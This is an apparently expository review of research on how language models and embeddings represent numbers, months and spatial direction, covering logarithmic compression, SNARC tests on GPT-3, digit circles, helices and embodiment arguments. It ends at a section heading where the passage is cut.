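In *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019) argue that patterns of word use reflect the relations between numbers. In embeddings trained on 2.8 billion words of English, the distance between the vectors for two number words from "two" to "twenty" correlated at 0.76 with the difference between the numbers. Adjusting for how often the two words shared a sentence hardly changed the correlation, so, as with the months, the similarity must come from the other words they appear with. Together, these distances and the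 variance of each vector accounted for 80% of the variation in the ratios between numbers. Results were similar in nine languages, including Esperanto.

Word frequency may explain much of this. The frequencies of the two words alone accounted for 77% of the variation in ratios, and adding the measures from the embeddings raised this to 85%. The same analysis accounted for only 25% of the variation for months, which Rinaldi and Marelli take as a sign that numbers are special. But they numbered the months from 1 to 12, which treats December and January as maximally different, so embeddings that arranged the months in a ring would do badly on this test.

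Frequency could also explain the compression directly. Dehaene and Mehler (1992), in *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, found that in seven languages or cultures number words become rarer as the numbers grow, with peaks at reference numbers such as 10, 12, 20 and 50. The theory of efficient coding, from research on the senses, links such frequencies to spacing. A system with limited capacity should spend most of it on the values it meets most often. In the simplest version, each value gets space in proportion to its frequency. If frequency falls as $1/n$, the position of $n$ on the line is the total of the frequencies up to that point:

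$$q(n)=\int_1^n\frac{ds}{s}=\ln n$$

which is a logarithmic line. Small numbers are spread out because they come up so often.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* tests whether text meets this condition. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that frequency fell as $1/n^{0.77}$, fairly close to the ideal exponent of 1. However, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, found an exponent of about 2 for number words from 1 to 99 in books in six languages, and nearly the same profile for numbers written as digits. A number ten times as large is about a sixth as common by the first count and about a hundredth as common by the second. The difference may come from the range of numbers or the kind of text, since web pages are full of dates, prices and scores.

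It matters which is right. The table shows what the simplest version of efficient coding predicts for each exponent.

| Frequency falls as | Gap from 1 to 2, as a multiple of the gap from 8 to 9 |
|---|---:|
| $1/n^{0.77}$ (web documents) | 3.9 |
| $1/n$ (logarithmic line) | 5.9 |
| $1/n^{2}$ (books) | 36 |

All three predict compression, but the amounts differ widely. The web figure predicts positions that follow $n^{0.23}$, which is less compressed than the nearly logarithmic spacing Cacioli found in Llama and Mistral. The book figure predicts far more compression. Other versions of the theory make different assumptions about what the system optimises, and Cacioli cites one that gives roughly logarithmic spacing for any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5. So number frequencies predict the direction of the effect reasonably well but its size rather poorly.

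Round numbers would better test whether models space numbers by frequency. Pajot and colleagues report that multiples of ten are at least ten times as common as their neighbours, so a model that did this should leave extra room around 20 and 30. Cacioli's study can't show whether models do, because all its numbers above 9 were round.

Efficient coding also explains only the spacing of numbers that are already in order. Cacioli's comparison nouns were matched to the numbers for frequency, but their arrangement followed meaning. Something other than frequency must put the numbers in order, and the obvious candidate is the similarity of the contexts they appear in.

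Cacioli calls the evidence correlational. The web documents are from a public collection and may not match the text Llama and Mistral were trained on. Even if they matched perfectly, this would not show that the frequencies caused the spacing. Testing that would require training models on text with altered frequencies, such as text in which large numbers are as common as small ones, and seeing whether the compression disappeared.

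### From word embeddings to language models

The proofs about symmetry cover algorithms that learn only from co-occurrence counts. A language model learns from sequences of words, and nobody has derived its activations from the counts in the same way. The evidence that the theory extends to language models is that its predictions fit. The ring of months in Gemma 2 2B fits the formulas, and so does the open curve of years. Karkada and colleagues also plotted the main components for 48 US states, which varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts if nearby states appear together more often.

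There is some reason to expect the fit, because several studies have found that language models learn the statistics of word pairs early in training, before more complicated patterns. Later learning might then build on a geometry already in place.

But models also do things that a fixed table of counts can't explain. When Gemma was given "May" on its own, the word's representation was out of line with the other months at every layer, but when "May" appeared in a sentence, its representation moved into place over successive layers. The theory has gaps even for embeddings, because its simplest version assumes that the table of associations has no negative eigenvalues, and Wikipedia's table has about as many negative as positive ones. As a result, the formulas predict the relative strengths of the waves well but usually miss their absolute size.

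Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations that accounted for about 90% of the variation in the locations of places and in the years when historical figures died. To test how much of this information is already present in word embeddings, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on the same names, replacing the activations with the average of each name's word embeddings. The new probes accounted for 50–59% of the variation in location and 42–57% in year of death, depending on the embeddings.

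The gap between the two is large, so averaged word vectors are not enough by themselves. But Barenholtz found that Llama's advantage lay mostly in putting people in the right century and places in the right country. Within a century or a country, all the representations ordered items poorly. A model with a detailed time line ought to do better. Some of the advantage also came from identifying which person a name refers to. Barenholtz also tested vectors trained on links to each person's Wikipedia article, which can distinguish people with the same name. These vectors matched Llama 2 7B on year of death, in a comparison limited to the 63% of figures who had one.

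Language models may still contain more than word associations, but a successful probe is poor evidence that they do unless it beats a probe on word embeddings by a good margin.

### What the statistics record

A defender of the shared-structure view can accept nearly all of this. "Ski" appears near "December" because snow falls in winter, at least in the northern countries that English Wikipedia mostly describes. The counts then carry the structure of the year into the model, so the model's ring still comes from the year. Karkada and colleagues' own explanation of the deletion test fits this reading because it depends on a single variable, the time of year, that affects thousands of words at once.

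Word statistics may also reflect how people think. Dehaene and Mehler considered four reasons why large numbers are rare in text: flaws in the sample, how people write numbers, the environment, and how people represent numbers mentally. They concluded that the first three could not fully explain the pattern. Pajot and colleagues agree, noting that 24 is more common than 26 in all six languages they studied, although English builds both from equally ordinary words. They argue that people find 24 easier to think about because it breaks down into small factors. They concede that the environment may also contribute, since egg boxes hold 12 or 24 for practical reasons. Other researchers think larger numbers are generally rarer because people have less need to mention them, as with ninety things compared to two.

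Rinaldi and Marelli interpret their own results similarly. They believe that an ancient sense of approximate quantity, which people share with other animals, shapes how people use number words. If so, a compressed number line in a language model would resemble the human one because the human one helped shape the text the model learned from. The model's line would still be a product of word statistics, but that alone would not explain the resemblance.

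The two views make different predictions where text and the world differ, and in two such cases the embeddings follow the text. The curve of years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the First and Second World Wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of articles about them. Years are evenly spaced, so a learner that had picked up only their order and spacing would not be expected to produce these kinks. Similarly, the stars formed a sphere in the embeddings only when the text was about finding them.

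### A ring with no first month

This derivation is least informative about direction. In the four-season example, the two circular patterns have equal strength, so any rotation of them fits the table equally well, wherever it puts winter. Reversing the order of the seasons also leaves the table unchanged. The counting method removes another possible clue by treating "April, then May" and "May, then April" as the same event. Storan and colleagues note more generally that any month can be the starting point, but "no choice is canonical".

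People's circles of months, by contrast, usually have December near the top and run clockwise. The same problem arises with numbers. If the association between two numbers depends only on how far apart they are, the table of associations for 1 to 9 stays the same when the order is reversed, so it doesn't determine whether 1 goes on the left or the right.

Text could supply a direction in other ways. "January" presumably appears near "new" and "first", and "December" near "end". Small numbers might appear near "left", or come first in lists often enough for a model that processes words in sequence to pick up the pattern. All of these would be departures from the symmetry, so the proofs don't predict them, and someone would have to measure each one in the text and then look for it in the model.

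## The view that human mappings need a body and a culture

People learn which side is left through physical experience rather than from written descriptions. They have two hands, read pages that start at one edge, and use rulers with the small numbers at one end. On the body-and-culture view, this experience gives human mappings their direction, and a model trained on text doesn't have it.

If someone swapped the words "left" and "right" in every text ever written, a model trained on the altered text would be the same as before with the two words exchanged, and it could not detect the change. People would notice at once because they know which hand they write with. A text-only model can therefore link small numbers with the word "left" only if its training text does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) makes the general point that text contains the relations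 among words but not what people perceive when they use them. The paper compares a text-only model to a person born blind, who can learn most aspects of animals' appearance from language but does worst on colour.

### Metaphors built on experience

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract subjects through concrete ones they know from seeing and moving. According to this view, called conceptual metaphor theory, English speakers say that prices "rise" because they have seen many times, since childhood, that adding to a pile makes it taller.

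The theory explains "high" and "low" numbers better than it explains the SNARC effect. A growing pile gets taller but doesn't move to the right, and English speakers rarely describe a large number as being on the right. The horizontal number line therefore needs a more specific explanation.

Pitt, Scales and Casasanto (2018), in *Time and numbers on the fingers*, propose that people arrange time or number in their minds the way they experience it arranged in space. They call this the CORE ("correlations in experience") principle. Reading should therefore affect the mental layout of time but not of number, while counting on the fingers should affect both, because each finger corresponds to a number and a moment in the count.

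*Multi-directional mappings in the minds of the Tsimane’* suggests that people's mappings at first reflect correlations in the natural world, which run in many directions, and that cultural practices could then strengthen one direction over the others. This theory fits the finding that Tsimane' adults, as a group, had no preferred direction. It also fits evidence that some link between space and quantity comes before language. Newborns up to three days old reacted when length increased together with number or duration, but not when one increased as the other decreased.

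### Counting backwards on the fingers

When people count up on their fingers, larger numbers also come later, so the effects of time and number are hard to separate. Pitt, Scales and Casasanto had 128 people count down instead. Half counted from 10 on the left thumb to 1 on the right thumb, and the other half counted in the opposite direction. After counting for about 22 minutes, participants pressed left or right keys to classify either spoken numbers as above or below 5 or spoken months as before or after June.

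The table gives the slopes in milliseconds per number or month, where a more negative slope means a stronger left-to-right mapping.

| | Counted down to the right | Counted down to the left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Later moments during training | Right | Left |
| Larger numbers during training | Left | Right |
| Slope for months | −8.39 | −2.37 |
| Slope for numbers | −6.95 | −11.65 |

Each mapping was stronger in the group whose training matched it, so the same finger movements shifted the mappings of time and number in opposite directions. This is hard to explain if people use a single mental line for both. It also supports the claim that the pairing matters, since a general habit of moving rightward would have affected both mappings alike.

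The mirror-reading experiment weakened the mental timeline but left the SNARC effect unchanged. Pitt and Casasanto (2016), in *Reading experience shapes the mental timeline but not the mental number line*, report that it reduced the slope for months from −18.6 to −8.3.

Neither kind of training reversed a mapping. Every average slope stayed negative, although the one for months after counting to the left was too close to zero to count as an effect. The finger-counting study also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much either group's mapping changed. A critic who thinks the SNARC effect arises in working memory could argue that 22 minutes of counting only put a new sequence there and changed nothing more permanent.

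Language may also be one of the experiences that shape these mappings. In other experiments, training people to use new spatial metaphors for time changed how they estimated durations. If sentences can alter a person's mapping, a model's lack of a body doesn't by itself rule out a similar mapping in the model.

### Spatial intuitions without a body

Wicke and Wachowiak (2024), in *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, tested how much bodily intuition is conveyed by text. They repeated three experiments inspired by image schemas, which are simple patterns such as balance, support and verticality that infants are thought to learn from moving and perceiving.

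In two of the experiments, American students had rated from 1 to 7 how strongly phrases such as "stand the test of time" related to these patterns. GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation with the students' of between 0.55 and 0.63, depending on the set of phrases. The averages for two versions of Llama 2 ranged from 0.23 to 0.45. So a system without a body can learn a fair amount about balance and support from text.

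Some of the remaining gap may come from the method, because the students could compare phrases with each other, while the models rated them one at a time. GPT-4 gave "the clock stands on the mantle" 1 out of 7 for balance, while students gave it 4.46. When Wicke and Wachowiak showed GPT-4 that phrase together with "stand in awe", it raised the score to 4.

In the third experiment, people chose which of four arrows best represented verbs such as "lifted" and "pushed". GPT-4 chose among arrow characters, and its preference for horizontal or vertical arrows correlated with people's at just over 0.8. This looks like the best evidence that a model can learn spatial mappings from text, but it concerns only the axis. Wicke and Wachowiak merged left with right and up with down because the correlations disappeared when they treated the four directions separately. When the version of GPT-4 that accepts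 images was given the original drawings, the correlation fell to about 0.57, and an open vision model showed none. Wicke and Wachowiak think this is because vision models learn mostly from photographs.

Language models' trouble with left and right in descriptions of rooms does not show that they need a body. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that models did far worse on questions about viewpoint than on simple facts about where objects were. In English, for instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89% on the simple facts and 26% on viewpoint. But in a pilot study with the same text-only format, people scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Since people have bodies, the difficulty must come at least partly from working from text.

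### What comes to mind for abstract words

If people understand abstract words through experience, models should differ most from them on the aspects of meaning that depend most on experience. Xu, Peng and colleagues found roughly this in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), when they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words. For dimensions such as emotion and ease of imagining, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. For the senses and bodily movement, it was 0.35 and 0.57.

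GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and it improved most on dimensions that people associate with vision, as the body-and-culture view would predict. But OpenAI published little about how the two models differed, so training on images is only one possible cause.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 more recent models a less structured task. Each model listed four related properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". Another model sorted these into four kinds: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and associations between words. The researchers measured whether the models used each kind for the same nouns as people did.

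No model's average correlation with people exceeded about 0.38, while two groups of people would be expected to correlate at 0.97. The models listed more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. In a second experiment, which used 235 abstract words and sorted the answers differently, the best correlation between a model and people was 0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people.

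The gap shrank when the models rated words instead of listing properties. The best model reached 0.76 when rating how strongly 751 nouns related to dimensions such as colour, emotion and quantity, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.87. On the 93 words that both tasks shared, models reached 78% of the ceiling for ratings and 32% for free listing. Models evidently encode much about which words people connect with experience, but produce less of this information when not prompted for it directly.

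That contrast fits the idea that models learn traces of experience without relying on experience themselves, but it could have other causes. Training a model to be a helpful assistant changes what it lists, and versions without that training were moderately closer to people. In the first experiment, the models worked with English translations of nouns that German speakers had seen in German. The ceiling also compares two groups' averages, whereas ten runs of the same model are more like asking one person ten times. These differences could explain some of the gap between 0.38 and 0.97, but seem unlikely to explain all of it.

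Chlapanis and colleagues also examined two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. For most dimensions, the best-matching feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. The match was weaker for the group of dimensions containing space, quantity and time, the subjects that people's mappings connect. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because both models come from one family.

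### Turning hands into words

The body-and-culture view makes its clearest predictions about direction. Shaki and colleagues' experiments on GPT-3 seem to be the only direct test of the SNARC effect in a language model. They had to use several substitutes in their method because GPT-3 had no hands and no useful response times.

The words "left" and "right" took the place of the two hands. Confidence took the place of speed:

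$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{correct answer})}{P(\text{correct answer}) + P(\text{incorrect answer})}$$

GPT-3 gave the answer a probability close to 1 when the number words had normal spelling, so no difference between conditions could show up. To make the task harder, the researchers put two or more spaces between the letters, as in "o n e", and went up to 20. Since GPT-3 always computed the same probabilities for the same prompt, they varied details such as punctuation and the order of the instructions instead of testing many participants.

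There were five tasks, all using the number words from "one" to "nine" except "five":

1. Answer "left" or "right" according to whether the number is smaller or larger than 5.
2. Make the same judgement, but answer with a symbol such as "!" or "@". The instructions assign each symbol to one size of number and also to words associated with one side.
3. Answer "left" or "right" according to whether the number is odd or even.
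4. Do the same, with the question "Is the number greater than five?" placed just before the number word.
5. Do the same as in task 3, then write whether the number is greater than five.

Shaki and colleagues also ran every task with "down" and "up" instead of "left" and "right". The table gives GPT-3's average confidence. In the human-like pairing, small numbers go with "left" or "down" and large ones with "right" or "up".

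| Task | Left/right, human-like | Left/right, opposite | Down/up, human-like | Down/up, opposite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Size | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 2. Size, with symbols | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 3. Odd or even | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 4. Odd or even, size question first | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 5. Odd or even, size question after | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

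The human-like pairing scored higher in every task that mentioned size, though by a negligible margin for "down" and "up" in task 2. In task 3, the classic task used with humans, the horizontal effect was 0.14 in the opposite direction, almost as large as the human-like effect of 0.17 in task 1. If the task 1 result is evidence of a human-like number line, then the task 3 result is evidence against it.

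A link between "even" and "right" can't easily explain the reversal. Leaving out "five" gives two odd and two even numbers on each side, so the effect of such a link should roughly cancel out.

The results are also less certain than they appear from their p-values. Most of these are below 0.001, but the tests treated variations of one prompt as separate observations. The tests therefore show only that GPT-3 responded consistently to these prompts, and the result may not generalize to other language models. Shaki and colleagues also left out levels of spacing at which GPT-3 was almost certain under both pairings. This was reasonable because such cases can't reveal an effect, but it makes the average differences larger than they would be across all the prompts.

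### Why GPT-3 might pair small with left

Reading direction can't have affected GPT-3 in the way it is supposed to affect people, because the model received tokens one after another, which Shaki and colleagues compare to listening. They consider two other explanations, that "large" and "right" are both associated with "good" or that GPT-3 somehow imitated the human effect. Papers about SNARC were probably in its training data, but Shaki and colleagues doubt that GPT-3 would have turned a finding about reaction times into a rule for assigning probabilities.

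The double meaning of "right" may explain part of the result in task 4. The prompt asked whether the number was greater than five just before giving the number, and "right" can mean yes. With the opposite pairing, GPT-3's confidence fell to 0.45, so on average it favoured the wrong answer. It may sometimes have been answering the question about size instead of the one about odd and even. Confidence also fell, to 0.38, with "down" and "up", so the double meaning isn't necessary for the drop, since "up" doesn't mean yes. But "up" goes naturally with "greater", so the same confusion between questions could have produced that result.

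Task 2 is better evidence of a link between the concepts because its answers were symbols. But the effect was smaller, at 0.09, and the instructions still included the word "right".

Programming tutorials are one obvious place where the human effect could appear in text, though Shaki and colleagues find it hard to see how it could. In a binary search tree, a standard way of storing sorted data, smaller values go to the left and larger ones to the right. Explanations of it repeat instructions very like those in task 1. GPT-3 could complete computer code, so its training data presumably included many of these explanations. School lessons about number lines are another likely source. Either source would also explain why the effect depended on mentioning size, since neither links "left" with small numbers when the question is about odd and even. Nobody seems to have checked whether removing such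 text from the training data would remove the effect.

They also found that GPT-3 was more confident about the order of neighbouring months than of distant ones. People show the same pattern when they judge order within a calendar year, probably because they have memorised the list. A model can learn this pattern from text, where "March" often appears just before "April", without having a body or representing the months along a line.

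Small changes in wording could also affect the results. Shaki and colleagues had GPT-3 compare pairs of numbers with one written in capital letters, as a substitute for large print. When the question used "less" and "greater", GPT-3 was more confident if the smaller number was capitalized, but with "smaller" and "larger", it was more confident if the larger number was. Because the effect changed direction with synonyms, it is poor evidence of a stable mapping. They didn't try the SNARC tasks with the same range of synonyms.

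These experiments used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that is now several generations out of date. The researchers suggested testing GPT-4 next, but no SNARC test on a current model appears to have been published since. Repeating the old test may not be enough, because newer models would probably have little difficulty with spaced-out letters.

### An Arabic model that starts on the left

Models that process images have a left and a right in their input, so reading direction might affect them more directly. Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* with 50 pairs of pictures, each placed side by side in both orders. They told two models to "Describe the image" and noted which picture each described first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started with the one on the left in 97% of cases. So did AIN, a model with additional training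 on Arabic.

This does not rule out reading direction as the primary cause, although Chaudhary and colleagues say it does. AIN is an existing model that was later trained on the Arabic material, so it may have kept a tendency from its earlier training. They acknowledge this, and say that a model trained entirely on right-to-left data would give more conclusive evidence. The prompt they quote is also in English, which might have led AIN to follow English conventions.

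Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that the models' habit of starting on the left comes from how they encode position or the order in which they process patches of an image. It could also come from the people who wrote the training descriptions. The guidelines for two large collections of described images contained no instruction to start on the left, but Chaudhary and colleagues didn't check the order in the descriptions themselves. With screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL usually began on the left even when told to go from right to left.

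The study doesn't test for the SNARC effect, because a model could start every description on the left without linking "left" to small numbers. Under the CORE principle, the order in which someone describes a scene would relate more directly to time than to number.

### Training on Arabic, Hebrew and English

The decisive test would compare models trained from scratch on each of the three languages, with the same design, size and amount of text. Training several models per language would show how much the results vary by chance. The training text should contain no passages in other languages and no computer code, because programmers everywhere put smaller values in the left branch of a search tree.

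Arabic and English text files both store characters in reading order, so the order doesn't indicate to a text-only model that Arabic runs leftward on the page. Any difference between Arabic and English models in where they put small numbers would have to come from what people had written. The test is therefore a clean measure of how much of a culture's spatial habits its writing preserves.

Researchers could look for the link in each model's activations, using the cosine between the step from 1 to 9 and the step from "left" to "right". Tasks like those of Shaki and colleagues would show whether the link affects answers. The main explanations predict different results:

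| Source of the link | English | Hebrew | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and quantity alone | None | None | None |
| "Large" and "right" both go with "good" | Small with left | Small with left | Small with left |
| Writers' spatial habits | Small with left | Weak or none | Weak, none or reversed |

The second row assumes that writers in all three languages treat the right as the better side. Hebrew and Arabic have different words for "right" the direction and "right" meaning correct, so the test would at least remove that ambiguity.

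The predictions in the last row are vague because the evidence from readers of Hebrew and Arabic is mixed. The test should therefore include time, because the direction in which people map time follows their reading direction more closely. If models reflected their writers' habits, one trained on Hebrew would link "earlier" with "right", and one trained on English would link it with "left".

If the models differed in this way, text alone would be enough to convey the direction of the time line, and people might learn some of it from language too. If the models showed no difference while Hebrew and English readers did, the human direction would have to depend on something absent from text, such as eye movements across the page. That would be the best evidence yet for the body-and-culture view. Retraining the models without any sentence that mentions a number or a time near "left" or "right"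 would show whether a link came from explicit statements or from patterns across the rest of the text.

Some suitable models may already exist. *Goldfish* (2024) presents single-language models for 350 languages, so a first attempt might not require training new ones. If these models can't follow the instructions in a SNARC task, researchers can still compare their activations.

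## Do numbers in models lie on a line?

Asking whether a model puts small numbers on the left assumes that it arranges numbers along a line. The shared-structure and word-statistics explanations for why models squeeze large numbers together also assume a line. But researchers who examined similar models in other ways have found a circle for each digit, and waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers.

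### Circles for digits

A component that repeats with a fixed period is called a Fourier feature. One with a period of 10 gives each number $n$ the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10}\right)$$

so its position depends only on its last digit. The table compares distances from 3 in four codes, using a step of 0.1 for the even line and a radius of 1 for the circle.

| | 3 to 4 | 3 to 8 | 3 to 13 |
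|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Even line | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic line | 0.29 | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| Circle | 0.62 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Circle and even line together | 0.63 | 2.06 | 1.00 |

On any number line, whether evenly spaced or compressed, 13 is further from 3 than 8 is. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 3 and 13 are at the same point, and 8 is on the opposite side. Combining the circle with the line separates 3 from 13, but they are still closer together than 3 and 8.

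Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to find one such circle for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the probes got every digit of a new number right 91–92% of the time. For digits in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%. Mistral receives numbers one digit at a time, but Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, so the token for 375 doesn't show that the number ends in 5. Llama must have learned this from how the number appears in text.

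They also tried to read the entire number from a single circle with 2,000 positions, and succeeded less than 1% of the time. This is weaker evidence against a number line than it looks, because a reading that is off by one counts as a failure. A line that recorded size only approximately, as people's mental number line seems to, would also fail this test.

Llama's mistakes are better evidence. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong. Noisy addition along a number line should mostly produce answers that are off by one or two. Llama also compared pairs of numbers that differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when they differed in the units digit, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. The human distance effect predicts that 121 and 221 are much easier to compare than 121 and 122.

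To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and had the model add zero to the number. The output matched the prediction exactly 10–15% of the time and was close about half the time. Moving the activation along a line to reach a particular number worked less than 1% of the time. So the circles affect the output, though Levy and Geva accept that models may also represent numbers in other ways.

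### Adding a line to the circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models represent numbers with both a line and circles. They studied the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and modelled each activation as a combination of a straight line and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line plus one circle makes a helix, and they use the same word for the version with four circles. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out clearly in the activations. They chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

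They then tested how much of the information the model needs this simplified version keeps. While the model processed a problem containing the wrong number, they replaced that number's activation with the helix's version of the right number's activation and measured how much the score for the right answer rose. They did the same with the circles alone and with a polynomial, which can follow almost any smooth line, including a compressed one. The table gives each version's best result as a share of the full activation's result.

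| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add another number | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| Divide by 5 and drop the remainder | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% |

For addition, a smooth number line performs badly, and the circles account for nearly all of the helix's effect. For division, the line performs as well as the helix, probably because the answer depends more on a number's size than on its last digit. For multiplication, even the helix captures only two thirds of the effect, while the same number of principal components captures 85%. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations may have more structure than a helix captures.

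The helix also conflicts with the firmest human prediction. If the circles are round and at right angles to each other and to the line, the squared distance between two numbers is

$$\|h(a)-h(b)\|^2 = s^2(a-b)^2+\sum_T 4r_T^2\sin^2\frac{\pi(a-b)}{T}$$

where $s$ is the step along the line and $r_T$ is the radius of the circle with period $T$. As with translation symmetry, only the difference between the numbers matters, which rules out compression. In GPT-J, the first principal component for 0 to 99 was also roughly straight, with no obvious compression. This measurement comes from the output of the model's first layer, whereas most of the evidence for compression comes from later layers of other models and a wider range of numbers. It is still a counterexample to the idea that models always compress numbers.

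A helix can appear without a digit code. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports one in Llama 3.1 8B for the number of characters in a line of text, which the model needs to track to break the line in the right place. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation. The model has to compute this count, so the shape can't come from the digits of a written number.

### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

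Different models learn very similar codes for numbers, which seems to support the shared-structure view. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every pair of models. Probes built from sine waves could also recover exact numbers from ordinary sentences, with accuracy above 90% in most of the layers tested.

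But much of what the models share comes from decimal notation. The numbers 3 and 13 end in the same digit, but as quantities they are no more alike than 3 and 8. Nothing would lead a network that learned about number from pictures of dots to form a circle with ten positions.

The agreement can also be shallow. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every system they examined that had learned from ordinary text, including old word embeddings, and even in a plain list of how often each number appears. Round numbers are more common, so the list has regular peaks, but knowing how common a number is doesn't tell you whether it ends in 3 or 7. They prove that a strong repeating pattern doesn't guarantee that the digits can be read out. For example, numbers ending in 3 can have a distinctive average position and still be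 so scattered that they overlap with numbers ending in 7.

Researchers trained networks with about 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same text to find out what makes digits readable. They then used a linear probe to identify each number's last digit from its embedding, and scored its accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Score for last digit |
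|---|---:|
| Unaltered | 85 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77 |
| One number per sequence | 45 |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 29 |
| Numbers replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The repeating component appeared in all five cases. Whether the digits were readable depended on which words and other numbers were nearby, as the word-statistics view predicts. However, word2vec, a simple embedding algorithm, scored only 29 on the unaltered text, so the language model learned something from that text that word2vec missed.

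The network's design also matters. An LSTM, an older kind of language model, scored about zero on the same text until Fu and colleagues added connections that carry each layer's input to the next. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network during training, had a smaller and less consistent effect. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised the score from 72 to 85 for the standard design but lowered it from 80 to 77 for another design, Mamba-2.

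In networks trained only on addition, the code for numbers depended on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. When numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into blocks of three. The network then had to add each pair of blocks and keep only the last three digits of the sum, and its code developed clear periods of 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted into one token, the network didn't have to do this. Its code varied with the optimizer and the random starting point, and digits couldn't be read from it.

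The periods also changed with the base. Networks that learned addition in base 15 developed periods of 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, no readable digit code appeared. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers. If so, the body influences how models represent numbers, but this influence is unrelated to left and right.

### Numbers as strings of characters

Models also process digits that aren't quantities, such as the 911 in a phone call. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects models' similarity ratings for numbers. They had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with a distance based on the ratio of the two numbers and with edit distance, which counts the characters one would have to change,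 add or remove to turn one number into the other. By edit distance, 100 is as close to 200 as it is to 101.

On average, the ratio measure accounted for 61% of the variation in ratings and edit distance for 21%. Together they accounted for 73%, so adding spelling explained about 12 percentage points more than size alone. Replacing the ratio measure with the plain difference between the numbers reduced the total to 57%, which is further evidence of compression.

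Context changed how much edit distance and the ratio measure each accounted for, but both still contributed. Edit distance accounted for 31% when the prompt wrote the numbers as `str(…)`, which marks text in Python code, and 16% when it used `int(…)`, which marks whole numbers. Unfamiliar notation had a larger effect. In Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio measure fell from 78% in base 10 to 34% in base 4, while edit distance rose from 11% to 37%.

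Spelling can also lead to wrong answers. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which test tube was closer to a concentration of 785 parts per million, one at 685 or one at 791. On questions like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose the number with the more similar spelling 37% of the time, and 47% when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time at either length. These models are now old, and the GPT-4o result suggests that newer ones would rarely make this mistake, even if their similarity ratings still mixed size with spelling.

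The number of digits also affects the spacing between numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between activations for the numbers 4 to 20 in six models. On a logarithmic line, the step from 9 to 10 would be about as long as the average step in this range. In the models, it was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the others, while the steps around 15 were ordinary. Llama showed the jump even though it has a single token for each of these numbers, so a change in the number of tokens can't fully explain it. The models showed no similar jump between cold and hot temperatures.

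Cacioli found another jump at 100 and hardly any at 150. Kantamneni and Tegmark also report a sharp break at 100 in GPT-J's first principal component. Cacioli describes the jump at 100 as 4 to 13 times larger than the one at 10, but the comparison isn't quite fair. His formula adds a fixed jump of 1 to the logarithmic distance, and the largest logarithmic distance between 70 and 130 is only 0.62, so the fixed jump is larger than any logarithmic distance in that range.

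### Two meanings of "linear"

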